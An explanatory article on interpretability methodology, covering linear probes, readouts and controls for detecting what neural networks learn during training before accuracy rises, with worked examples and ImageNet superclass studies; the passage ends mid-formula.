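# What a Neural Network Has Learned Before Its Accuracy Shows It

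## What does it mean for a network to have learned something its outputs do not show?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, compares its answers with the correct ones and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, often repeating this many thousands of times. Researchers usually track progress by accuracy, the share of examples the network answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the final answers, but the network does many intermediate computations to produce each one. In image classifiers, language models and small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have found information about the right answer, or its broad category, in these intermediate computations while accuracy was still low or no better than guessing.

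### Representation and readout

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to one of 1,000 kinds of object. It has a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each list is a representation of the input, and h is the one that enters the final layer. The final layer, called the readout, multiplies h by a table of weights W with one row per class. This gives the scores z = Wh, where the score of class k is the dot product of h with row w_k. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

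*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides networks at this point because simple feed-forward networks, convolutional image classifiers and the transformers behind language models all have a linear last layer. In a language model, the "classes" are the tokens of the vocabulary (words and pieces of words), and the readout has a row for each token.

Training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with the weights. The softmax function turns each score into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of examples and shifts every weight, in the readout and in the layers below it, slightly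 in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one such step.

Since W and h change together, the scores alone do not reveal which of them moved. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, a preprint on language models, write the change in a token's score between two checkpoints as

Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

A score can rise because the representation has moved along a fixed row of the readout, because the row has moved towards a fixed representation, or because both have moved.

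Native accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's own readout gives the right answer. To examine h without that readout, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they fit afterwards to frozen representations to test whether a property can be read from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they have adjustable parameters of their own but do not change the network.

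### A class that the readout misses

A representation with two coordinates is enough to show how a probe and a readout can give different results. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has learned to place every cat at +1 on the first coordinate and every dog at −1. The second coordinate is +1 for photographs taken indoors and −1 for those taken outdoors, and half the photographs of each species were taken indoors. The readout's row for "cat" is (0, 1) and its row for "dog" is (0, −1), so it gives the first coordinate no weight.

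| Photograph | h | Cat score | Dog score | Network's answer | Answer after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, indoors | (+1, +1) | +1 | −1 | cat | cat |
| Cat, outdoors | (+1, −1) | −1 | +1 | dog | cat |
| Dog, indoors | (−1, +1) | +1 | −1 | cat | dog |
| Dog, outdoors | (−1, −1) | −1 | +1 | dog | dog |

Native accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. A refitted readout with the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) scores 100% on the same four representations, because the first coordinate separates cats from dogs perfectly. The original scores contain no information about species, since a cat is exactly as likely as a dog to get a cat score of +1. No other statistic computed from those outputs, whether loss, ranking or confidence, would therefore recover the distinction.

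He and colleagues explain disagreements in real language models in the same way. In a choice between two answers, the readout can use only the difference between its two answer rows, here (0, 2), whereas a probe takes its direction from the labels. If h separates the answers along some other direction, h contains the information but the outputs do not show it. They report a case close to the textbook one in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with public checkpoints. At training step 512, a probe classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb form was at chance.

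### Accuracy as a threshold

If training now adds weight to the first coordinate, the "cat" row becomes (a, 1) and the "dog" row (−a, −1), with a growing from zero. An outdoor cat gets a cat score of a − 1 and a dog score of 1 − a, so the network misclassifies it until a exceeds 1. At a = 0.9, the probability of the correct class on the misclassified photographs has risen from 0.12 to 0.45, and the average loss over all four photographs has fallen from 1.13 to 0.41. Accuracy is still 50%, and it rises to 100% once a exceeds 1.

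The jump comes from the definition of accuracy. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* that a classification is correct if the right class outscores the others on that input, by any margin. With more classes, the hidden change can be larger. Suppose a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.01 on every input and one wrong class 0.90. Training raises the right class to 0.45 and lowers the wrong one to 0.50. The loss falls from 4.61 to 0.80, but accuracy stays at zero. If another 0.03 of probability then moves from the wrong class to the right one, every answer becomes correct.

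Even the exact probability a network gives the correct class often doesn't determine whether its answer is right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question whose correct option has probability 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all 0.6. If the correct option has a probability above one half, it must be the most probable. A short proof in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to show that training accuracy is 100% when the loss on every training example is below log 2, about 0.69. With C classes, the most probable class must have a probability of at least 1/C. For a network with 1,000 classes, a loss between 0.69 and 6.91 on a given input is therefore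 compatible with either a right or a wrong answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If success means that a smoothly growing internal score has passed a threshold, the success rate can jump while the score rises slowly. The scoring rule is therefore part of the definition of the ability, along with the models and the questions. But accuracy over a whole test set jumps only when many items cross their thresholds at about the same time, and climbs gradually if they cross one after another.

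Even when a threshold keeps progress from changing the accuracy, the progress still appears in the loss and the probability of the correct class. Progress is harder to detect when the readout ignores the first coordinate of h, because changes in that coordinate don't affect the outputs and can only be found by measuring h directly.

### Three claims about hidden progress

Discussions of what networks learn before their accuracy rises often run together three claims that need different evidence.

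It can mean that a probe can read the correct labels from the network's internal representation before the network outputs them. The probe-output gap measures this as probe accuracy minus native accuracy on the same items, with the same labels and scoring rule. In the cat-and-dog example, the gap is 50 percentage points. Chou and colleagues treat a large gap of this kind as a sign that the readout performs worse than the representation would allow.

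The requirement that both measurements cover the same thing rules out some striking comparisons. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of word learning in small language models, reports that a probe recovered the pairing of nouns with shapes at 99.2% accuracy for nouns from the training data, while the models stayed at chance on a related test with new nouns. Subtracting one figure from the other would compare memory for old pairs with generalisation to new words.

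A different claim is that the representation contains structure broader or finer than the labels. A network that learns to name 300 kinds of thing may also separate animals from inanimate objects, although it has no output for "animal". Researchers can fit a probe to these broad categories, called superclasses, as Alain and Bengio noted. But comparing the probe's accuracy with the network's native accuracy on the 300 classes does not show a probe-output gap. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common superclasses and once in 300 attempts with 300 equally common classes, so a probe at 90% on the superclasses and a network at 10% on the classes may differ mostly because the first task is easier. A fairer comparison would also grade the network's own answers by superclass, counting "dog" as correct for a photograph of a cat.

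The remaining claim is that some internal measure starts to change before accuracy does. Chou and colleagues track the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which the representations can be randomly projected while keeping an even chance of separating the classes with linear boundaries. A lower number means a more robust separation. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer new ones correctly only much later. Depending on the task and the architecture, about 5% to 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test inputs happened before test accuracy began to rise sharply. This is good evidence that the representation was changing while the network seemed to have stopped improving. It does not show how many test answers anyone could have read from h at that time, because the critical dimension is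 not a count of correct answers and can keep falling after a probe already separates the classes without error.

Only the claim about reading the same labels is strictly about a gap between the probe and the output. The other two claims can be true even when that gap is zero.

### Training time, depth and finished models

Researchers also speak of information "emerging" from layer to layer in a trained network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error on the 1,000 ImageNet classes fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that probe accuracy on 300 classes peaked only at the end of the deeper ResNet152. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) similarly studies arithmetic in language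 models, ordering items such as carries and result digits by the layer at which a probe reads them almost perfectly.

All of these orderings describe a single forward pass, in which a network with fixed weights computes an answer from one input. They don't show when the network learned each kind of information during training. A distinction that is readable only in the last layer may have been readable there since an early checkpoint, and one that is readable in the first layers may have appeared late in training. Studying when information appears during training requires probing the same layer at different checkpoints. The last representation is the most convenient one to probe because only the readout lies between it and the answer.

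A gap in the middle of training may close a few hundred steps later, but models that have finished training can also hold information that their outputs don't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight language models and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier ranked the answers better than any of the scores they derived from the models' output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. A single finished checkpoint is not enough to tell whether this information had been present for a long time, or whether other facts went through a similar phase before the models could state them.

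### Available and expressed

He and his colleagues call information "available" once a linear probe can read it from the hidden state, and "natively expressed" once the network's own readout ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

A probe can do well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small classifier of handwritten digits before any training, its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success is therefore evidence of availability only if the probe does better than suitable controls, including the same probe on a network with random weights.

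Expression covers more than accuracy. A network expresses information to the extent that its outputs reflect it, and at a = 0.9 the animal's species was already affecting the probabilities, although no answer had changed. What counts as expressed also depends on the alternatives a test allows. The measure used by He and colleagues compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it counts a plural subject as expressed when "are" outscores "is", even if a third word outscores both.

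Neither term means knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues remark that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. They define it relative to a method of scoring answers, so one model can have more or less of it depending on the method. On availability, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient to show even that a representation is linear in the property concerned. Information that a probe can read may also play no part in the network's own predictions, so calling it knowledge takes a further argument about how the network uses it. Correct answers need that argument too, since the original readout in the example labels every indoor cat correctly by detecting that the photograph was taken indoors.

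## How is a network probed while it trains, and when can the probe be trusted?

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image classifiers in 2016. According to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, two groups working on language arrived at the same idea independently that year. To follow training, Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3, an image classifier, at four moments over two weeks and saw the probes' errors fall from close to 100%. They also built a deliberately unwieldy 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The shortcut made the network trainable, but the probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal, which could not have been seen from the loss alone.

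### From checkpoints to two curves

Researchers should save checkpoints most often early in training, including one at step 0, when the weights are still random. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, through twenty checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and then fifteen more at widening intervals. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, spaced 1,000 steps apart from step 0 to step 36,000. Both works are single-author preprints. Even this spacing can miss the phase of interest, since the gap between probe and output in Pythia-6.9B was measured at step 512.

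At each checkpoint the researcher freezes the weights, runs the same inputs through the network and stores the activations. The layer and the position must stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. In a language model, the researcher can read a single token or average over several. Wilam reads the first token of each programming construct, whereas Reblitz-Richardson averages over the whole sentence. Storing the activations makes it practical to fit many probes. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read stored activations for 6,000 a second from disk. Some layers have hundreds of thousands of features, enough for a probe to fit random labels, so Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 features or pooled neighbouring values.

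The usual probe is a regularised logistic regression, fitted separately for each layer and checkpoint. Given n items with representations h_i and labels y_i, the fit chooses a weight matrix V and a bias b that minimise

J(V, b) = −(1/n) Σ_i log softmax(V h_i + b)[y_i] + λ‖V‖².

The first term is the cross-entropy loss from training, and the second penalises large weights. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a false minimum. However, using the same penalty strength λ for all checkpoints can distort the learning curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* found that linear probes with a fixed penalty explained 88% of the variance in object positions from the features of DINOv3, a trained vision model, and 33% from the same architecture with random weights. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the fitting data, raised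 the untrained figure to 66%, so much of the apparent benefit of training had come from the fixed penalty.

A probe should be scored on items that are new to it and, ideally, to the network. A random split can put two photographs of the same dog, or two prompts from one template, on opposite sides, which inflates the score by letting the probe recognise a test item instead of classifying it. Splitting a pair of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite labels can lower the score, because the nearest training example has the wrong label. Wilam therefore holds out whole families of prompts that share a structure, and Reblitz-Richardson keeps both sentences of a pair on the same side of the split when testing the dataset for word-level cues.

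An onset rule reduces the resulting curve to a single training step, the onset. The researcher picks a threshold before seeing the results and takes the first checkpoint at which the measure passes it and stays above it. The second condition matters because low thresholds are easy to cross by luck. Reblitz-Richardson counts a layer as encoding a property once the probe reaches an accuracy of 0.6 on a two-way choice, and one of the test sets has 80 sentences. A probe that guessed each label independently would reach 0.6 on 80 sentences about one time in twenty. With 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, some chance crossings are almost certain. The onset also varies with the random seed. For one moral distinction, the average onset over four seeds was step 5,000, but single seeds ranged from 4,000 to 7,000. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, an onset recorded at step 5,000 could have happened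 at any point after step 4,000 and up to step 5,000.

The last step is to plot the probe's accuracy beside native accuracy on the same items, with one threshold for both. Some gap in favour of the probe is expected. If the probe predicts the classes the network trains on and takes the last representation as input, the network's readout is one of the possible linear probes, so without the penalty, the best probe cannot have a higher loss than the readout on the items used to fit it. The size of the gap on held-out items and how it changes during training are more informative than its existence. The gap can be negative if the probe has too few labelled examples. A readout swap, which scores one checkpoint's representations with another checkpoint's readout, requires no new fitting.

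### Measures without a fitted classifier

Since a probe learns, part of its success may be its own. Several measures avoid the fitting step, though most still need labels.

The simplest is the nearest class mean. For each class c, compute the average representation μ_c over some labelled examples, then assign a new item to the class whose average is closest:

ŷ(h) = argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖².

Expanding ‖h − μ_c‖² gives ‖h‖² − 2μ_c·h + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for every class. The rule therefore picks the class with the highest value of μ_c·h − ½‖μ_c‖². This is a linear classifier like the probe, except that its weights come from averages rather than optimisation.

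The nearest-mean rule can miss information that a fitted probe would find. In the cats and dogs example, suppose species is still ±1 on the first coordinate, but the indoor–outdoor coordinate is +3 for indoor animals and −3 for outdoor ones, and 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs are indoors. The class means are then (1, 1.8) and (−1, −1.8). An outdoor cat at (1, −3) is closer to the dogs' mean, so the rule gets every outdoor cat and indoor dog wrong and scores 80%. A logistic regression can learn to ignore the second coordinate and score 100%. The nearest-mean rule can't do this, so a rising score is good evidence of structure, but a low score may only mean that something else varies more.

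Similarity matrices test for structure among the classes instead of the ability to name them. With μ̄ as the average of all class means, the similarity of classes i and j is the cosine

S_ij = (μ_i − μ̄)·(μ_j − μ̄) / (‖μ_i − μ̄‖ ‖μ_j − μ̄‖).

A reference matrix can come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from broad to narrow terms and supplied ImageNet with its classes. One common choice is R_ij = 1/(1 + d_ij), where d_ij is the number of links on the shortest path between the two nouns. The agreement is the rank correlation between the entries of S and R above the diagonal. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 such pairs, but they are not independent, because each class appears in 999 of them. A significance test should therefore shuffle the class names and recompute the correlation, leaving the matrix otherwise intact. Similar pixels can also produce agreement, since many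 animals appear against grass and many vehicles against roads, so the same calculation should be run on raw images and on an untrained network for comparison.

RankMe needs no labels at all. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed it for self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images. Stack the representations of N inputs into a matrix Z and compute its singular values σ_k, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

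RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j,

plus a tiny constant in p_k for numerical stability. The exponent is the entropy of the normalised singular values, so the result is a smooth count of the directions in use. Four equal singular values give exactly 4. If one has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models and 11 datasets and found that, within one training method, a higher rank generally went with better probe accuracy. They warn against using it to compare different methods. They also found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and on a dataset of car models the highest rank did not give the best result. They compared separate runs, not successive checkpoints of one run. Within a run, a supervised classifier may approach neural collapse late in training,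 when all examples of a class share nearly one representation. The representations then span about as many directions as there are classes, so RankMe can fall while accuracy reaches its maximum. RankMe also does not measure which distinctions the directions encode. In the first version of the cat-and-dog example, RankMe is 2, and it would still be 2 if the first coordinate encoded the time of day.

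### Controls and the errors they catch

An untrained baseline runs the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, to show how well the probe does before the network has learned anything. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.3% when the contextual layers had random weights. Those random layers still received trained word representations as input, so the comparison measured only what the contextual layers had learned. A study that starts from step 0 should randomise all the weights, ideally with several seeds.

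An input-only probe classifies the raw input, such as pixels or the words of a sentence without their order, instead of the network's hidden states. It shows whether surface features are enough to predict the labels. A classifier of single words reached 63% on a set of sentences in which only context was supposed to decide whether an act was moral, according to Reblitz-Richardson, who required the hidden states to beat such a baseline by at least 10 points. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, similarly compared BERT, a widely used language model, with isolated word vectors in eleven languages. BERT's representations gave more information about parts of speech in only five of them. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that the network computes anything from context.

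Shuffling the labels destroys every relation between input and label, so a sound procedure should then score at chance. A higher score points to leakage between the fitting and test items or to a mistake in the evaluation. Wilam's probes passed this test with a score of 0.50. But the test does not detect reliance on surface cues, because shuffling also breaks the relation between those cues and the labels.

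A more targeted shuffle can keep a suspected cue in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.

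Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to detect memorisation by the probe. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

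| Representation | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained contextual layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

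The larger probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but more than 21 points more accurate on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained layers, but they are almost 11 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that probes on the untrained layers rely more on recognising individual words.

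The same idea applies to superclasses. To check a probe that separates animals from objects, researchers can divide the same classes into two random groups of the same sizes and fit another probe to those. This check matters most late in training. Once the examples of each class form a tight cluster and the class means point in independent directions, a linear boundary can separate any group of classes from the rest. A probe could then separate cats, lorries and violins from the other classes as easily as it separates animals from objects, so high accuracy on "animal" would show only that the network separates the individual classes.

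*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags. Its own probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can contain nothing relevant to a random task, because the random tags depend on the word's identity, which the representation often contains.

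Pimentel and colleagues object to the distinction behind control tasks. In information theory, the information that a representation R gives about a label T is the reduction in uncertainty I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). If a probe q has cross-entropy H_q(T | R), then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" argues that there is no reason to limit a probe's complexity, because a better probe gives a tighter bound on the information a representation contains about the label. It also notes that processing cannot add information about the label, so BERT's representations contain no more of it than the original sentence.

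Their argument about information is correct, which makes information the wrong quantity for studying training. If an untrained network gives every input a different representation, an unlimited probe could recover every distinction between inputs. Training changes how easily a restricted classifier can extract a distinction. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run away. Whether a distinction is "available" therefore depends on the kind of probe, so a study should fix that kind in advance and keep it simple.

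Description length turns ease of extraction into a number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the representations and their labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at items t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. After each block, both sides fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, where a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

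L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their representations),

where p_i is the probe fitted after block i. The total is small only if the probe does well after few examples. On parts of speech, a probe reached 97.8% on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on a random one, which looks like a minor difference. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. In another test, on ELMo's context-free word layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173.

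The method suits training curves because it can distinguish representations whose final accuracies are nearly equal, and Voita and Titov found it stable across probe sizes and random seeds. It takes more computation, since every layer at every checkpoint needs a series of probes. It also needs a large dataset, because Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the examples, which would be less than one sentence in a set of 240 pairs.

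### Harmful requests in an untrained network

Experiments on OLMo 3 7B, a larger open language model, show that a probe can score highly before the model has learned what the probe is meant to detect. In an exploratory, unreviewed analysis, researchers sampled 39 checkpoints and collected harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and ordinary instructions from a different dataset. At each checkpoint they drew a direction from the average representation of the harmless requests to that of the harmful ones and scored new requests along it. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher close to initialisation and stayed near the maximum throughout training. The high early score does not show that the model could recognise harm, because it had not yet learned any language.

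The probe could separate harmful from harmless requests early in training because the two use different words, and even random weights map different words to different vectors. When another language model rewrote the test requests in different words with the same meaning, early AUROC dropped to between roughly 0.6 and 0.8, then rose unevenly during training.

The probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones by style as well as vocabulary. The researchers also used test sets in which they made the harmless requests by editing the harmful ones, replacing the harmful content but keeping the sentence structure. The untrained network then scored about 0.5 to 0.7, and the scores rose more steadily during training. When the researchers paraphrased only the harmless copies, which changed their structure too, the high early scores returned because the two groups again differed in style.

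The untrained baseline exposed the problem, and the matched test sets helped to explain it. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed it. The problem also affected similarity matrices. In the untrained model, the directions for violence, drugs and financial crime already formed a cluster, with privacy as an outlier. An orderly pattern among categories can therefore show learning only if it differs from the pattern at step 0.

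### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

Probes can also reach near-perfect accuracy so early that they can't measure much of what the network learns later. Wilam used probes to test whether OpenCoder-1.5B distinguished a Python construct, such as a real *for* loop, from the same word in a comment, a string or a name. In the untrained model, median accuracy was 0.653 over 164 constructs for probes on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and 0.802 over 31 constructs for probes on the units inside one layer. The median was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and about 4 billion tokens, and 0.999 at the end of training, about 2 trillion tokens later.

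The untrained baseline was far lower, which is good evidence that training made the distinction available. But the distinction could have emerged at any point in the first 1,000 steps, and nearly all the constructs scored above 0.99, so the probe could not rank them. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar plateau in OLMo-2 1B. The accuracy of a probe that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones averaged about 95% across all layers by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. The representation may still be changing when probe accuracy levels off near its maximum.

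Wilam proposes measuring the neurons directly, without the classifier. A calibrated concept profile first rescales each neuron's activation x at the position of interest to z = (x − μ_0)/σ_0, where μ_0 and σ_0 are that neuron's mean and spread on ordinary code at similar positions. The profile has one entry per neuron, which is the average z over real uses of the construct minus the average z over the same word in other roles. Comparing profiles from two independent sets of prompts shows how much the profile changes by chance, and this amount is used as the unit of noise. Between the first two trained checkpoints, when the probe was already at its ceiling, the profile moved by a median of 8.56 units, compared with 3.56 between later checkpoints at the same spacing.

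The profile can change without the model improving, because the same ability could shift from some neurons to others. Removing the neurons with the largest entries gives better evidence. Compared with removing random neurons, this hurt the model's predictions more at later checkpoints. Changing the mix of surrounding code in the prompts moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, so comparisons are safest with the same prompts at every checkpoint.

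Reblitz-Richardson keeps the probe and adds noise. The critical noise of a layer is the smallest σ in a fixed list, from 0.1 to 10, at which adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate pushes the probe's accuracy below 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson calls a layer fragile if its critical noise is low. Suppose every item lies at distance m on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Noise moves each item across the boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about 4m. Critical noise can therefore keep rising with m long after accuracy without noise has reached 100%.

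The same formula has a weakness, which is that critical noise depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations double in size, m doubles and so does the critical noise, although the distinction has not changed. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical activation was about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones, and late layers tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise in raw units. After rescaling, the ratio fell to about 2, and most of the apparent change after the accuracy plateau also disappeared. This correction removes much of the original case for using fragility to follow training. Stronger evidence comes from models fine-tuned on different texts. Their peak probe accuracies were 0.74 to 0.75, but their mean critical noise was 5.63 after training on bare moral statements, 6.94 after moral stories and 7.38 after ordinary text.

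The experiments also don't rule out that the probe relies on some surface cues. Reblitz-Richardson describes three standard checks, which are holding out whole words, testing on paraphrases and swapping words adversarially, but did not run them. Instead, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds of moral sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no key words with them.

Description length and the tuned probe's margin are probably the easiest measures to add to an existing study for tracking training. Wilam's median margin changed after accuracy had levelled off, rising from 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint to 16.5, then falling to 14.8. Margins, like the noise test, depend on the size of the activations, so they need the same rescaling.

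### What a successful linear probe leaves open

Even a probe that passes its controls supports only a limited conclusion. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* argues that a wide enough random network makes almost any smooth property of its input linearly readable. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. At that width, probe accuracy could no longer distinguish the untrained network from one trained to report the variables.

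The paper suggests running the regression in reverse. An ordinary probe predicts the property z from the representation f, whereas reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in f that a linear function of z explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

The score is close to 1 if the representation contains little besides z, and close to 0 if z makes up only a small part of it. At 1,024 units, the trained network scored 0.99 with a penalty on large weights during training and 0.78 without one, although ordinary probes were perfect in both cases. The untrained network's score levelled off at about 0.2. For object positions in drawn scenes, DINOv3 scored 0.18 and its untrained counterpart scored 0.02.

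A property can be available in a network even when reverse predictivity is low. A general-purpose vision model should represent more than the positions of a few objects, and doing so lowers its score on this measure. On two standard benchmarks, the properties could be decoded better from the trained DINOv3 than from an untrained copy, but the trained network had lower reverse predictivity. Low reverse predictivity does count against the stronger claim that the network organises its representation around the property, which needs evidence about how much of the representation the property takes up.

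Transfer is the more useful of the paper's tests for finding when a network learns something, because it also shows whether a probe relies on surface cues. Predictions from probes fitted to scenes in one drawing style had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in that style and 0.65 in a second style. For the untrained network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Training had produced directions that still partly tracked position when the drawing style changed. Only intervening on these directions can show whether the network uses them.

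### A checklist for claims about early learning

1. The probe and the network answer the same held-out items, with the same labels and scoring rule.
2. The checkpoints include step 0 and are close enough together to catch the probe between its baseline and its ceiling.
3. Related items stay on one side of the split, and the researchers tune the probe's penalty at each checkpoint.
4. The probe clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input.
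5. Shuffled labels bring it to chance, and random tags or random groupings of classes score well below the real ones.
6. It still works on items with different vocabulary, format or style.
7. The onset rule predates the results, and the reported date comes with its range over seeds and the spacing of the checkpoints.
8. Once accuracy is at its ceiling, claims about further change rest on another measure that allows for the size of the activations.

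## Do image classifiers separate broad categories before they can name the classes?

The 1,000 ImageNet classes come from WordNet, so each also falls under broader terms such as "dog", "animal" or "artifact". Researchers can use this hierarchy to check whether a network that cannot yet identify a beagle already treats it as a dog, or at least as an animal. They usually measure training time in epochs, or passes through all the training images.

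### Blocks of errors after one epoch

Early evidence came from confusion matrices, which count how often a network predicts class j when the correct class is i. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, reordered the matrices of several fully trained ImageNet classifiers so that similar classes were adjacent. More than 98% of the errors then fell within two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artifacts.

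To see when these blocks form, they trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and inspected its confusion matrix after each epoch. Both blocks were visible after the first epoch. During the second, they became more distinct, and smaller groups appeared inside them. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were between classes in the same narrow group.

Alsallakh and colleagues linked this order to the network's layers. The average responses of early-layer neurons to each class settled within the first two epochs, while responses in deeper layers kept changing for much longer. They also fitted a linear classifier to each layer and reported that early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer. But they do not say which epoch they tested, so the result does not show that the early layers could do this after two epochs.

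They then added branches to AlexNet that trained the first layer to sort images into three broad groups and later layers to sort them into more groups. The share of images whose correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. This result supports using group labels in training, but it is weak evidence about when a standard network learns the groups, because a standard network never receives those labels.

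### Superclass accuracy in the first epochs

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured the early grouping more precisely. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "bulldog". They trained four networks on ImageNet from random weights: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the smaller convolutional network MobileNet-V3, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They divided the classes into three superclasses, with 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, such as plants and geological formations. At each epoch they scored the network's top answer by its superclass, so "terrier" counted as correct for a beagle.

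Since three groups are easier to guess than 1,000 classes, Malashin and colleagues also scored the same answers on three random groups of the same sizes. If the network names the class correctly with probability a, its expected accuracy on random groups is

A_random = a + (1 − a) Σ_r P_r²,

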